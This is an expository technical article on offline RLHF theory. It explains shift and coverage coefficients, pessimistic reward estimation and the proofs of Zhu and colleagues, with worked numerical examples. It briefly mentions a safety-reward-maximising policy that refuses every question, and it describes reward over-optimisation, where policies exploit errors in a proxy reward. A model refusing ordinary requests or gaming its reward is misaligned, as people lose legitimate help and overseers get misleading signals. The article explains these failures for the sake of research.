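# Data coverage in the theory of offline RLHF, and why its coefficient can be enormous for long responses

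## Offline RLHF and what its guarantees promise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human preferences. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons are collected before training begins, so labellers cannot judge new kinds of response that the model starts to write.

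Theorists have proved that offline RLHF can produce a good model from enough comparisons, provided that the data contains enough of the responses that a good model would write. This assumption is called coverage. The shift coefficient measures how poorly the data covers those responses, and the theorems' bound on the error grows with the square root of the coefficient.

### Prompts, responses and policies

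The theory treats a language model as a policy, a rule π that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A response is the whole text and counts as one choice. Training starts from the initial model π0, which has already gone through pre-training and some fine-tuning on instructions. The behaviour policy μ is whatever wrote the responses in the comparisons. It may be π0, but *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers also use other open or proprietary models. The two responses in a pair may come from different models.

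A guarantee limits how much worse the learned policy π̂ can be than a target policy π*. The target is often the optimal policy, though many theorems hold for any target.

Learning is online when the labellers stay available during training. Developers train the policy, sample new responses from it, collect labels on them, and train again on the old and new data together.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

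Theorists usually assume that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a true reward r(x, y), and the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the labeller chooses between them at random. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is three units higher wins 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can be used to estimate only differences in reward. Dong and colleagues concede that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference, but defend it as a useful approximation.

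The developer fits the reward by maximum likelihood, picking from some family of reward functions the one under which the recorded choices are most probable. This means maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser). In practice the family is a neural network, but proofs often use a simpler family, weighted sums of d fixed features of the prompt and response.

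### Density ratio, KL divergence and the training objective

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The initial model, which in this example is also the behaviour policy μ that generated the data, gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1. The target policy π* gives each 0.5. The density ratio π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, so the target policy generates B five times as often as the behaviour policy does.

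The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π* from μ is the average logarithm of this ratio under π*. Here it is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5 ≈ 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence depends on the order of the policies, and the divergence of μ from π* is only 0.37 nats. Either divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical.

The usual training objective subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

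J(π) = expected reward under π − η × KL(π ‖ π0).

The KL weight η sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why reward alone is a poor goal. The policy that maximises it always gives the single top-scoring response, which removes variety, and a policy that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse every question.

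This objective has an exact solution. For a reward function r it is

π_r(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π_r into the objective. For a single prompt, J(π) becomes η log Z(x) − η KL(π ‖ π_r). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_r. In the two-response example, let B's reward exceed A's by 1.1 and set η to 0.5. The exponential factor for B is then about 9 times that for A, which exactly offsets the initial model's nine-to-one preference for A, and the solution is the even split that served as the target. Halving η to 0.25 pushes B up to 90%.

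Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Suboptimality and the square root of C/n

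The suboptimality of the learned policy is J(π*) − J(π̂), the value it gives up relative to the target. Some theorems leave out the KL penalty and compare expected rewards alone, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do. Xiong and colleagues split the penalised version into parts. Write r̂ for the fitted reward and let π̂ be the exact solution for r̂. Then

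J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − η × KL(π* ‖ π̂),

where E_π* and E_π̂ are averages over the responses of the target and of the learned policy. The first term is the amount by which the fitted reward undervalues the target's responses. The second is the amount by which it overvalues the learned policy's own responses, and it is the harder of the two to control, because the same data determined both the error and the policy under which one averages it.

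Neither average is over the responses in the data. Fitting on n comparisons makes the error e = r̂ − r small on responses like those that μ wrote, and a proof has to carry that accuracy over to π*. The density ratio does this. Reweighting by the ratio and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π*[|e|] = E_μ[(π*/μ) × |e|] ≤ √(E_μ[(π*/μ)²]) × √(E_μ[e²]).

Under standard conditions the last factor shrinks like 1/√n. The factor before it is √C, where C is the average density ratio under the target, about 2.8 in the two-response example. (Since comparisons fix only reward differences, the actual proofs apply the argument to differences between responses.) The product is a bound of the form

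error ≤ constant × √(C/n).

Theorems define the shift coefficient C differently, but it enters the bound in this way. The constant absorbs the complexity of the reward family, such as the number of features d, and the bound holds with a stated high probability.

Four times as much data halves the error bound, and a coefficient a hundred times larger requires a hundred times as much data for the same bound. If the constant in the bound is 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with C = 2.8 and 10,000 comparisons the error is at most 0.017. With C equal to a million and the same number of comparisons, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.017 again would take about 3.6 billion comparisons. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a huge C can make the guarantee useless, but it does not show that training will fail.

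### One prompt and three responses

A small example shows how training can fail. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1 for y1 and 0 for both y2 and y3. Labellers compared y1 with y2 in 999 of the 1,000 comparisons in the data, which is enough to estimate the difference between those two rewards to within about 0.07. They compared y1 with y3 once, so y3 makes up one in 2,000 of the responses in the data.

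Under the Bradley–Terry model, y3 wins its only comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If it wins, the likelihood keeps increasing with the estimated reward of y3, so maximum likelihood sets that estimate to the highest value the reward family allows. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimate will then always write y3 and get a reward of 0 when it could have gotten 1. More comparisons between y1 and y2 do not help. The risk also grows with the number of rare responses. With ten responses like y3, each compared once with y1, the probability that at least one wins is 96%. A real prompt has a vast number of rare responses, and picking the highest estimate favors responses whose rewards were overestimated by chance.

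Zhu and colleagues proved that there is a four-action problem in which the policy that is greedy on the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for every sample size n above one. A pessimistic policy, which scores each option by the lowest value consistent with the data, has an error that falls like 1/√n on the same problem.

The problem here comes from the second term of the decomposition, because the learned policy has moved to a response with a density ratio of 2,000. The data cover the target well, since a target that always writes y1 has a density ratio of 2, which is close to ideal.

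The KL penalty gives some protection, and how much depends on η. Suppose y3 has won, the ceiling puts its estimate 5 units above that of y1, and π0 has the same probabilities as the data. The expected true reward of π0 is 0.5. With η = 1, the solution produces y3 about 10% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.66, at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from π0. With η = 0.5, it produces y3 95% of the time and its expected true reward is 0.04, at a divergence of 7 nats. The estimated reward rises from π0 to the η = 1 solution, and again from there to the η = 0.5 solution.

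### Reward over-optimisation

Practitioners had seen this rise and fall in language models before the theorems for RLHF appeared, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

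As the policy moved away from the initial model, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. The gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and α and β are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

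Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to responses that had drifted outside the reward model's training distribution. Xiong and colleagues interpret the same curve as a lack of coverage, which fits the three-response case well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, on the Pythia family of open models, a well-tuned KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point, whereas a bonus for randomness did not.

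Later experiments reproduced the hump without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation task, using DPO and two related methods at seven KL weights each. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and with a weak KL penalty the best results often came after only a quarter of the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for the exact equation.

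The effect of the amount of data stayed unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. √(log M) grows very slowly, rising by 40% over their whole range, a 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while √M fitted clearly worse (0.803). They also proved a matching limit in a simplified model where every response has an independent Gaussian reward, so that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy; the experiments only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model.

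## From covering every policy to covering one, before 2023

Theorists first needed coverage for problems with many steps, such as steering a robot or planning a course of treatment. At each step the learner sees a state s and picks an action a, which brings a reward and leads to the next state. A policy π determines how often each state-action pair comes up. If d^π is this distribution and μ is the distribution of pairs in the data, the density ratio becomes d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a). RLHF with whole responses is the one-step case, called a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. If there is only one state, it is a multi-armed bandit and the actions are its arms.

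### Full coverage

*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) proved error bounds for a method that estimates the value of each state by repeated regression. The bounds grow with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how heavily future states can concentrate where samples are sparse. The paper assumed a simulator that generates samples on demand. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008) instead assumed a single recorded trajectory from a fixed policy. Its bound contains the same kind of coefficient, but the learner could not lower it by requesting more samples.

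Fitted Q-iteration, a close relative of these methods, estimates the total reward Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In each round it fits a function to the observed reward plus the highest current estimate at the next state. The final policy takes the action with the highest estimate. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) lists three requirements for fitted Q-iteration's guarantee. The family of functions must contain the true Q. It must also contain the result of updating any of its members, a condition known as Bellman completeness. Finally, the density ratio must stay bounded for every policy, which is full coverage.

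The survey by Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explains why the data must cover every policy. Let f be the fitted function, Tf the result of one more exact update, and π_f the policy that takes the action with the highest f. Then

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ (E_π*[Tf − f] + E_π_f[f − Tf]) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. In the one-step case γ is 0 and Tf is the true reward, so the two averages are the same two errors as in RLHF: undervaluing the target's responses and overvaluing the learned policy's own. Bounding the second average requires data that covers the learned policy, but nobody knows which policy that will be before seeing the data. The proof therefore assumes coverage of every policy that the algorithm might return, and its bound contains the largest coefficient among them.

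In some problems, that coefficient is enormous whatever the dataset. In Jiang and Xie's example, the states form a tree with |A| actions at each of H steps, and each path through the tree is a policy. The data has to divide its probability among |A|^H paths, so some path has a coefficient of at least |A|^H. With two actions and 20 steps, this is over a million. Text written token by token also forms a tree of this kind. But if d features determine the transition probabilities, some data distribution always keeps every policy's coefficient below |A| × d. Collecting that data requires a policy that explores well enough, and Uehara and Sun point out that finding one is extremely hard in large problems.

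### Pessimism in a bandit

A learner can do without full coverage if it takes account of how uncertain each estimate is. Consider a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. Let r̂(a) be the average observed reward of arm a and N(a) the number of times the arm appears in the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the width

b(a) = √(log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean r(a) lies within b(a) of its estimate. The pessimistic rule picks the arm â with the highest lower bound r̂(a) − b(a). Now take any other arm a′ as the target. When the intervals hold,

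r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a′) − b(a′) ≥ r(a′) − 2b(a′).

The first step uses the interval at â, the second uses the fact that â has the highest lower bound, and the third uses the interval at a′. The loss r(a′) − r(â) is therefore at most 2b(a′), which doesn't depend on the width of the interval at the chosen arm. If â is instead the arm with the highest estimate, the same reasoning gives a bound of b(a′) + b(â), and â may well have the widest interval.

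Here is a case with 1,000 samples, rewards of 0 or 1, and δ = 0.05:

| Arm | True mean | Samples | Estimate | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 900 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 97 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

All three samples of C gave a reward of 1, which happens with probability 6.4%. The highest-estimate rule therefore picks C and loses 0.30, while the pessimistic rule picks A. The pessimistic rule is guaranteed to lose at most 0.10 relative to A. For the highest-estimate rule, the guaranteed bound is 0.94, and lowering it to 0.10 would take about 900 samples of C as well, even though C is a bad arm.

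Pessimism can also miss a good arm. If C's true mean were 0.90 and the data were the same, the rule would still pick A and give up 0.20. The guarantee bounds the loss relative to C at 1.79, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1, but the guarantee relative to A still holds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the opposite strategy as standard in online learning, where the learner raises uncertain estimates so that it tries those actions and collects data on them.

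Arm a′ appears about n × μ(a′) times in n samples from μ. Substituting this count into 2b(a′) gives √(2C log(2|A|/δ)/n), where the shift coefficient C = 1/μ(a′) is the density ratio of a policy that always picks a′. This coefficient is 1.1 for arm A and 333 for arm C.

### Partial coverage

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this argument to problems with H steps. They call the error under the target policy "intrinsic uncertainty" and the error under the learned policy "spurious correlation". Spurious correlation can be large even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 arms all have a true mean of zero and the data contains one sample of each, with standard normal noise. The highest estimate will average about 3.2.

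Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a width Γ, and picks the action with the highest result. If the widths are valid, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the widths along the optimal policy's path. This is the bandit bound added up over the steps. Bad actions away from that path do not affect the bound, however common they are in the data, so the learned policy can be much better than the policy that produced the data.

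Jin and colleagues assume nothing about coverage. They require only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the real process, so whoever collects the data may choose actions in any way, even adversarially. Poor coverage makes their bound larger because it widens the uncertainty along the optimal path. When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, they prove that no algorithm can beat this bound on every problem by more than a factor that depends mainly on d and H. Pessimism removes the error from spurious correlation and leaves the error from intrinsic uncertainty, which no method can remove.

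In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured coverage of the optimal policy by C*, the smallest number for which d^π*(s, a) ≤ C* × μ(s, a) for every state and action. This is partial coverage, since C* depends only on how well the data covers the optimal policy, while the older coefficient took the maximum over all policies. C* = 1 means that the data comes from an expert who follows the optimal policy. If μ instead gives every state-action pair at least probability p, then C* is at most 1/p. Imitation had worked well on expert data and standard offline methods on data covering every pair, and Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted one method for the whole range.

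For bandits, they proved that the pessimistic rule loses at most a constant times √(C* log(2n|A|)/n) on average. When C* is 2 or more, no rule can improve on √(C*/n) in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The highest-estimate rule has no such guarantee. For every n of at least 500, they construct a bandit in which the best arm makes up over 90% of the data and that rule loses almost 0.3 on average. When C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data. Picking the most common arm then beats pessimism, and its error falls exponentially in n.

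With two or more states, pessimism is close to optimal over the whole range. For S states, the loss is at most about

√(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a matching lower limit. The algorithm does not need to know C*. With 1,000 states and 100,000 samples, the expression is 0.01 for expert data, 0.11 for C* = 2, and above 1 for C* = 101.

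The theorem shows how the error scales, but its penalty is far too large to use in practice. The squared width is 2,000 × log(2S|A|/δ) / N(s, a), with δ = 1/n. In the example above, with three actions and about 100 samples per state, the width is about 20 even for the best-covered action, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The penalties would outweigh the estimates, and the rule would in effect pick the most common action in each state. The rule also treats every state separately, so it can't be used for language models, where most prompts never occur twice.

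Uehara and Sun dealt with large state spaces by letting the learner generalise. The learner receives a family M of candidate models of how states change, one of which is correct, and for simplicity it knows the reward. It finds the model that makes the data most likely, keeps every candidate that nearly agrees with this model on the data, and scores each policy by its value under the worst remaining candidate. It then picks the policy with the best score. With probability 1 − δ the loss is at most a constant times

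√(C† log(|M|/δ)/n) / (1 − γ)²,

simultaneously for every target policy, whether or not it is optimal. The coefficient C† compares the squared error of a candidate model under the target policy with its squared error on the data, and takes the worst case over M. It is never larger than the largest density ratio. The theorem does not need Bellman completeness, but Uehara and Sun acknowledge that a family containing the correct model is usually a stronger assumption than one containing the correct Q.

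Jiang and Xie's survey puts the old and new guarantees side by side. Let F be the family of Q functions, Π the set of policies, and V the largest possible total reward. Both losses are at most a constant times

V × √(C log(|F||Π|/δ)/n) / (1 − γ).

C is the largest coefficient of any policy in Π for the method without pessimism, but only the target policy's coefficient for the pessimistic method. If the data does not cover the optimal policy, the pessimistic method still has a guarantee for any worse policy that the data covers. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any Q function consistent with the data gives that policy, so it does not require C as an input.

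Computing this score is harder than computing an ordinary estimate because it requires searching the family for the worst function that still fits the data. For functions that are linear in known features, this is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently, but Jiang and Xie consider efficiency less clear for neural networks. A guarantee that enumerates every policy, as this one does, mainly describes how much can be learned from the data.

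### Measures of coverage, from crude to fine

The largest density ratio is the crudest measure, because a single rare action can determine it. The average density ratio weights each action by how often the target takes it, so it can never exceed the largest ratio. Both depend only on probabilities, while finer measures also account for which errors the reward family allows.

Suppose there are three responses, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. Response y1 has features (1, 0), y2 has (0, 1), and y3 has (½, ½), so the reward of y3 is the average of the other two. The data contains 49.95% each of y1 and y2 and only 0.1% of y3. The target policy produces y1 and y2 45% of the time each and y3 10% of the time. The largest density ratio is 100, due to y3, and the average ratio under the target policy is 10.8. But the data doesn't need to include y3, because samples of y1 and y2 already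 determine both weights and hence the reward of y3.

The relative condition number captures this. If φ is the feature vector and v is an error in the estimated weights, the resulting error in the reward is v·φ. The relative condition number is the largest ratio, over all v, of the average squared error under the target to the average squared error on the data. Here it is 1, and it would stay 1 even if y3 were removed from the data and the density ratios became infinite. If y3 also had a feature that y1 and y2 lacked, removing y3 would make the relative condition number infinite too.

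The error ratio applies the same idea to any family of functions F, including neural networks, by comparing the errors f − r for f in F.

| Measure | Formula in the one-step case | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | max of π*/μ | 100 |
| Average density ratio | E_π*[π*/μ] | 10.8 |
| Relative condition number | max over v of E_π*[(v·φ)²] / E_μ[(v·φ)²] | 1 |
| Error ratio over a family F | max over f in F of E_π*[(f − r)²] / E_μ[(f − r)²] | at most 1 for linear rewards |

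Jiang and Xie describe an even smaller version of the error ratio, which averages the error under the target before squaring it, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. If every response has its own feature, this version equals the average density ratio, while the relative condition number equals the largest density ratio. In the earlier example with two responses, the average is 2.8 and the largest is 5. The smaller version is enough for estimating the target's average reward, but it does not ensure accurate estimates for individual responses.

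The finer measures are smaller only because they rely on stronger assumptions about the reward. If people liked y3 much less than the average of y1 and y2, no weights would fit all three responses, and a relative condition number of 1 would not bound the error on y3.

Uehara and Sun preferred the finer measures because in large problems the density ratio "could quickly become an extremely large quantity", which would make the guarantee vacuous. But one of their own theorems, for problems in which the learner has to discover the features from the data, still has a bound that depends on a ratio of this kind. Besides the relative condition number, the bound contains the largest value of π*(a|s)/μ(a|s), where μ(a|s) is the behaviour policy's probability of action a in state s. This factor is modest when each state offers a few actions and the behaviour policy tries all of them, but it equals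 the largest density ratio when an action is an entire response.

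## The pessimistic theorem for preference data, January 2023

The pessimistic guarantees of 2020 and 2021 apply only to data with a reward for every action, which preference data lacks. In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues adapted the pessimistic argument to comparisons. Their bound still grows with √(C/n), but C now depends on which pairs the labellers compared. A separate constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

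### Rewards from fixed features

Each prompt x and response y has a vector of d features, φ(x, y), and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y). The developer knows the features but has to learn the weights θ*. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues think of φ as a pre-trained network without its last layer, and θ* as the weights of a new last layer. They assume that no feature vector is longer than L and that θ* is no longer than B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

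For comparison i, let z_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability σ(θ*·z_i), which depends on the features only through their difference. Suppose a nonzero vector u satisfies u·z_i = 0 for every recorded pair. Then the probability of each recorded choice is the same under the weights θ and θ + u, so more labels on the same pairs cannot distinguish them.

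This is sometimes harmless. A feature that measures prompt length has the same value for both responses, so its weight has no effect on which response is better. But suppose a feature marks whether a response contains code, and labellers never compared a response with code to one without. The weight of this feature matters to a policy that has to choose between the two kinds, and the comparisons contain no information about it.

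Zhu and colleagues summarise the pairs in a d × d matrix, the covariance of the feature differences:

Σ = (1/n) × the sum of z_i z_iᵀ over all n comparisons.

For any direction w, the number wᵀΣw is the average of (w·z_i)², which measures how much the compared responses differed along w. It is zero when they never differed along w.

### How accurate the fitted reward is

Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood weights and w = θ̂ − θ* their error. Then √(wᵀΣw) is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the recorded pairs. Lemma 3.1 bounds a slightly larger quantity. With probability at least 1 − δ,

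√(wᵀ(Σ + λI)w) ≤ f, where f = c × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here c is a universal constant and I is the identity matrix. The developer chooses the small positive number λ, which ensures that the matrix has an inverse even if the pairs miss some direction. If the pairs cover every direction, λ can be zero, and f shrinks like √(d/n)/γ.

The constant γ comes from the curvature of the likelihood. The slope of the average negative log-likelihood at the true weights comes only from the randomness of the labels, so it is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Its size is about √(d/n) in the norm that matches Σ. Comparison i contributes a factor of 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)) to the curvature, where u = θ·z_i is the difference in reward, and γ is a lower limit on this factor. If a function has curvature γ and slope s at some point, its minimum is about s/γ away. Substituting √(d/n) for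 s gives the lemma.

The lemma treats the pairs as fixed and only the labels as random, so it holds whichever models wrote the responses. It still holds when the pairs are lopsided, but wᵀΣw is then small in some directions, and the estimated weights can be far off in those directions without violating the bound.

### The confidence set and the pessimistic policy

The confidence set contains every weight vector θ of length at most B for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f. By the lemma, it contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, cut off at length B. It is narrower in directions where the compared responses differed more often.

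Algorithm 1, which the paper calls pessimistic MLE, scores each policy by its value under the worst weights in this set:

Ĵ(π) = min over θ in the set of θ·(φ̄_π − v).

The vector φ̄_π is the average of the features of π's responses over all prompts, and v is a fixed reference vector, which can be zero for now. Leaving aside the limit B, the minimum has a closed form:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄_π − v) − f × √((φ̄_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄_π − v)).

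This is the fitted reward minus a penalty, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest score.

In the 2021 bandit, each arm had its own penalty. Here the penalty applies to the policy's average features, so errors can cancel between prompts. Suppose a policy's responses have the value +1 in some poorly covered feature for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half. An error in that feature's weight raises the estimated reward on one half by as much as it lowers it on the other, so the policy's estimated average reward is unaffected and the penalty for this feature is zero. Penalising each response separately would count the full uncertainty on both halves. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proves for a similar method that a penalty on the whole policy is less pessimistic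 than one on each sample.

### Proof of the bound

Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss of the pessimistic policy π̂ relative to the target π*. Let J(π) = θ*·φ̄_π be the true expected reward, and let J′(π) = J(π) − θ*·v. The subtracted number is the same for every policy, so it cancels in differences. Adding and subtracting the pessimistic scores gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

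Suppose that the confidence set contains θ*, which has probability at least 1 − δ.

- Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest score.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂) is at most zero, because Ĵ(π̂) is the minimum over a set that includes the true weights, and J′(π̂) is the value at those weights.
- J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is the largest value of (θ* − θ)·(φ̄_π* − v) over θ in the set.

Only J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*) remains to be bounded. Split θ* − θ into (θ* − θ̂) + (θ̂ − θ). Both θ* and θ belong to the set, so both parts have length at most f in the norm of M = Σ + λI. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, in the form a·b ≤ √(aᵀMa) × √(bᵀM⁻¹b), then bounds each part's contribution by f times the same square root. Together they give

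J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f × √C, where C = (φ̄_π* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄_π* − v).

This C is the shift coefficient. It enters in the last step, which converts a weight error measured on the recorded pairs into a reward error under the target policy. As in the earlier pessimistic bounds, there is no separate coefficient for the learned policy. With λ = 0, the bound becomes a constant times √(C(d + log(1/δ))/n)/γ. The theorem holds for any target policy, optimal or not. When v = 0, Zhu and colleagues call √C the "single concentratability coefficient".

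When λ = 0, C is also the maximum of (w·(φ̄_π* − v))² / (wᵀΣw) over all directions w. This is the smaller version of the error ratio that Jiang and Xie describe, applied to reward differences. Like every class coefficient, it depends on the features and not on how likely each response is.

Suppose 99.9% of the pairs differ by one unit in feature 1 only, and 0.1% differ by one unit in feature 2 only. Then C is about 1 if φ̄_π* − v is (1, 0), but 1,000 if it is (0, 1). In the second case, with n = 100,000 comparisons, C/n is 1/100, the same as the 100 comparisons that involve feature 2 would give by themselves.

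If no pair differs in feature 2, C is 1/λ. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root in f equal. C then grows in proportion to n and cancels the decrease in f, so the bound stays at a fixed multiple of B however many labels are collected.

### The reference vector

Subtracting v from every feature vector subtracts θ·v from every policy's reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same for any fixed weights θ. But it does change the penalty, because the worst weights for the difference between π and v may not be the worst weights for π alone. The pessimistic score must be based on a difference in reward because comparisons determine only such differences.

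The paper's example has one prompt and two responses with features

φ(y0) = (1, 1) and φ(y1) = (1, 0).

The feature difference is always (0, 1), up to sign, so the covariance matrix has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. The weight of the shared first feature has no effect on any comparison. Let the target always write y0. With v = 0,

C = 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ),

which is about 10,000 for λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The penalty charges the policy for not knowing the weight of the first feature, although this weight can't affect the choice between y0 and y1. With v = φ(y1), the vector φ(y0) − v is (0, 1), and C = 1/(1 + λ), which is at most 1.

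As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data for v. Another natural choice is the initial model's average feature vector, which makes the initial model's score exactly zero. If the initial model is among the candidates, the winning policy then scores at least zero. The proof also implies that, with probability 1 − δ, this pessimistic policy's true advantage over the initial model is at least its score, so it is no worse than the initial model even when poor coverage prevents an improvement.

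Later theory includes the comparison with a reference policy in the coefficient itself. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) still assumes that the reward is linear in known, fixed features, and it defines the coefficient as the largest value of a ratio over all directions w. The numerator measures how much the target's responses differ from the reference policy's along w. The denominator measures how much two responses from the fine-tuned model that supplied the data differ along w.

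### Four actions on which the plain method fails

Theorem 3.9 is the four-action result mentioned earlier. The plain method, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, loses at least 0.1 on average however large the number of comparisons n is, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls like 1/√n. Appendix B.3 of the paper constructs the problem with true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Labellers compare a1 with a2 n − 1 times and a2 with a3 once. The best action, a4, never appears in the data.

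The single comparison between a2 and a3 depends only on the first weight, whose true value is −1. As with y3 in the three-response example, the worse action, a2, wins with probability 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive and as large as B allows. The fitted reward of a1 exceeds that of a4 by the first weight, so the plain method then prefers a1 to a4.

For n = 10,000 and B = 2, the values after such an upset are roughly as follows. The penalties use v = 0 and f = 0.04, or twice the standard error of the second weight.

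| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The plain method picks a1 and loses 1.0. The published argument multiplies this loss by 0.26, the probability of the upset, and by 0.5 for typical results in the other comparisons, which gives 0.13. The argument requires more than 500 comparisons, although the theorem is stated for any n above 1. For large n, the upset alone makes the plain method choose a1, so the factor of 0.5 is conservative and the expected loss is about 0.27.

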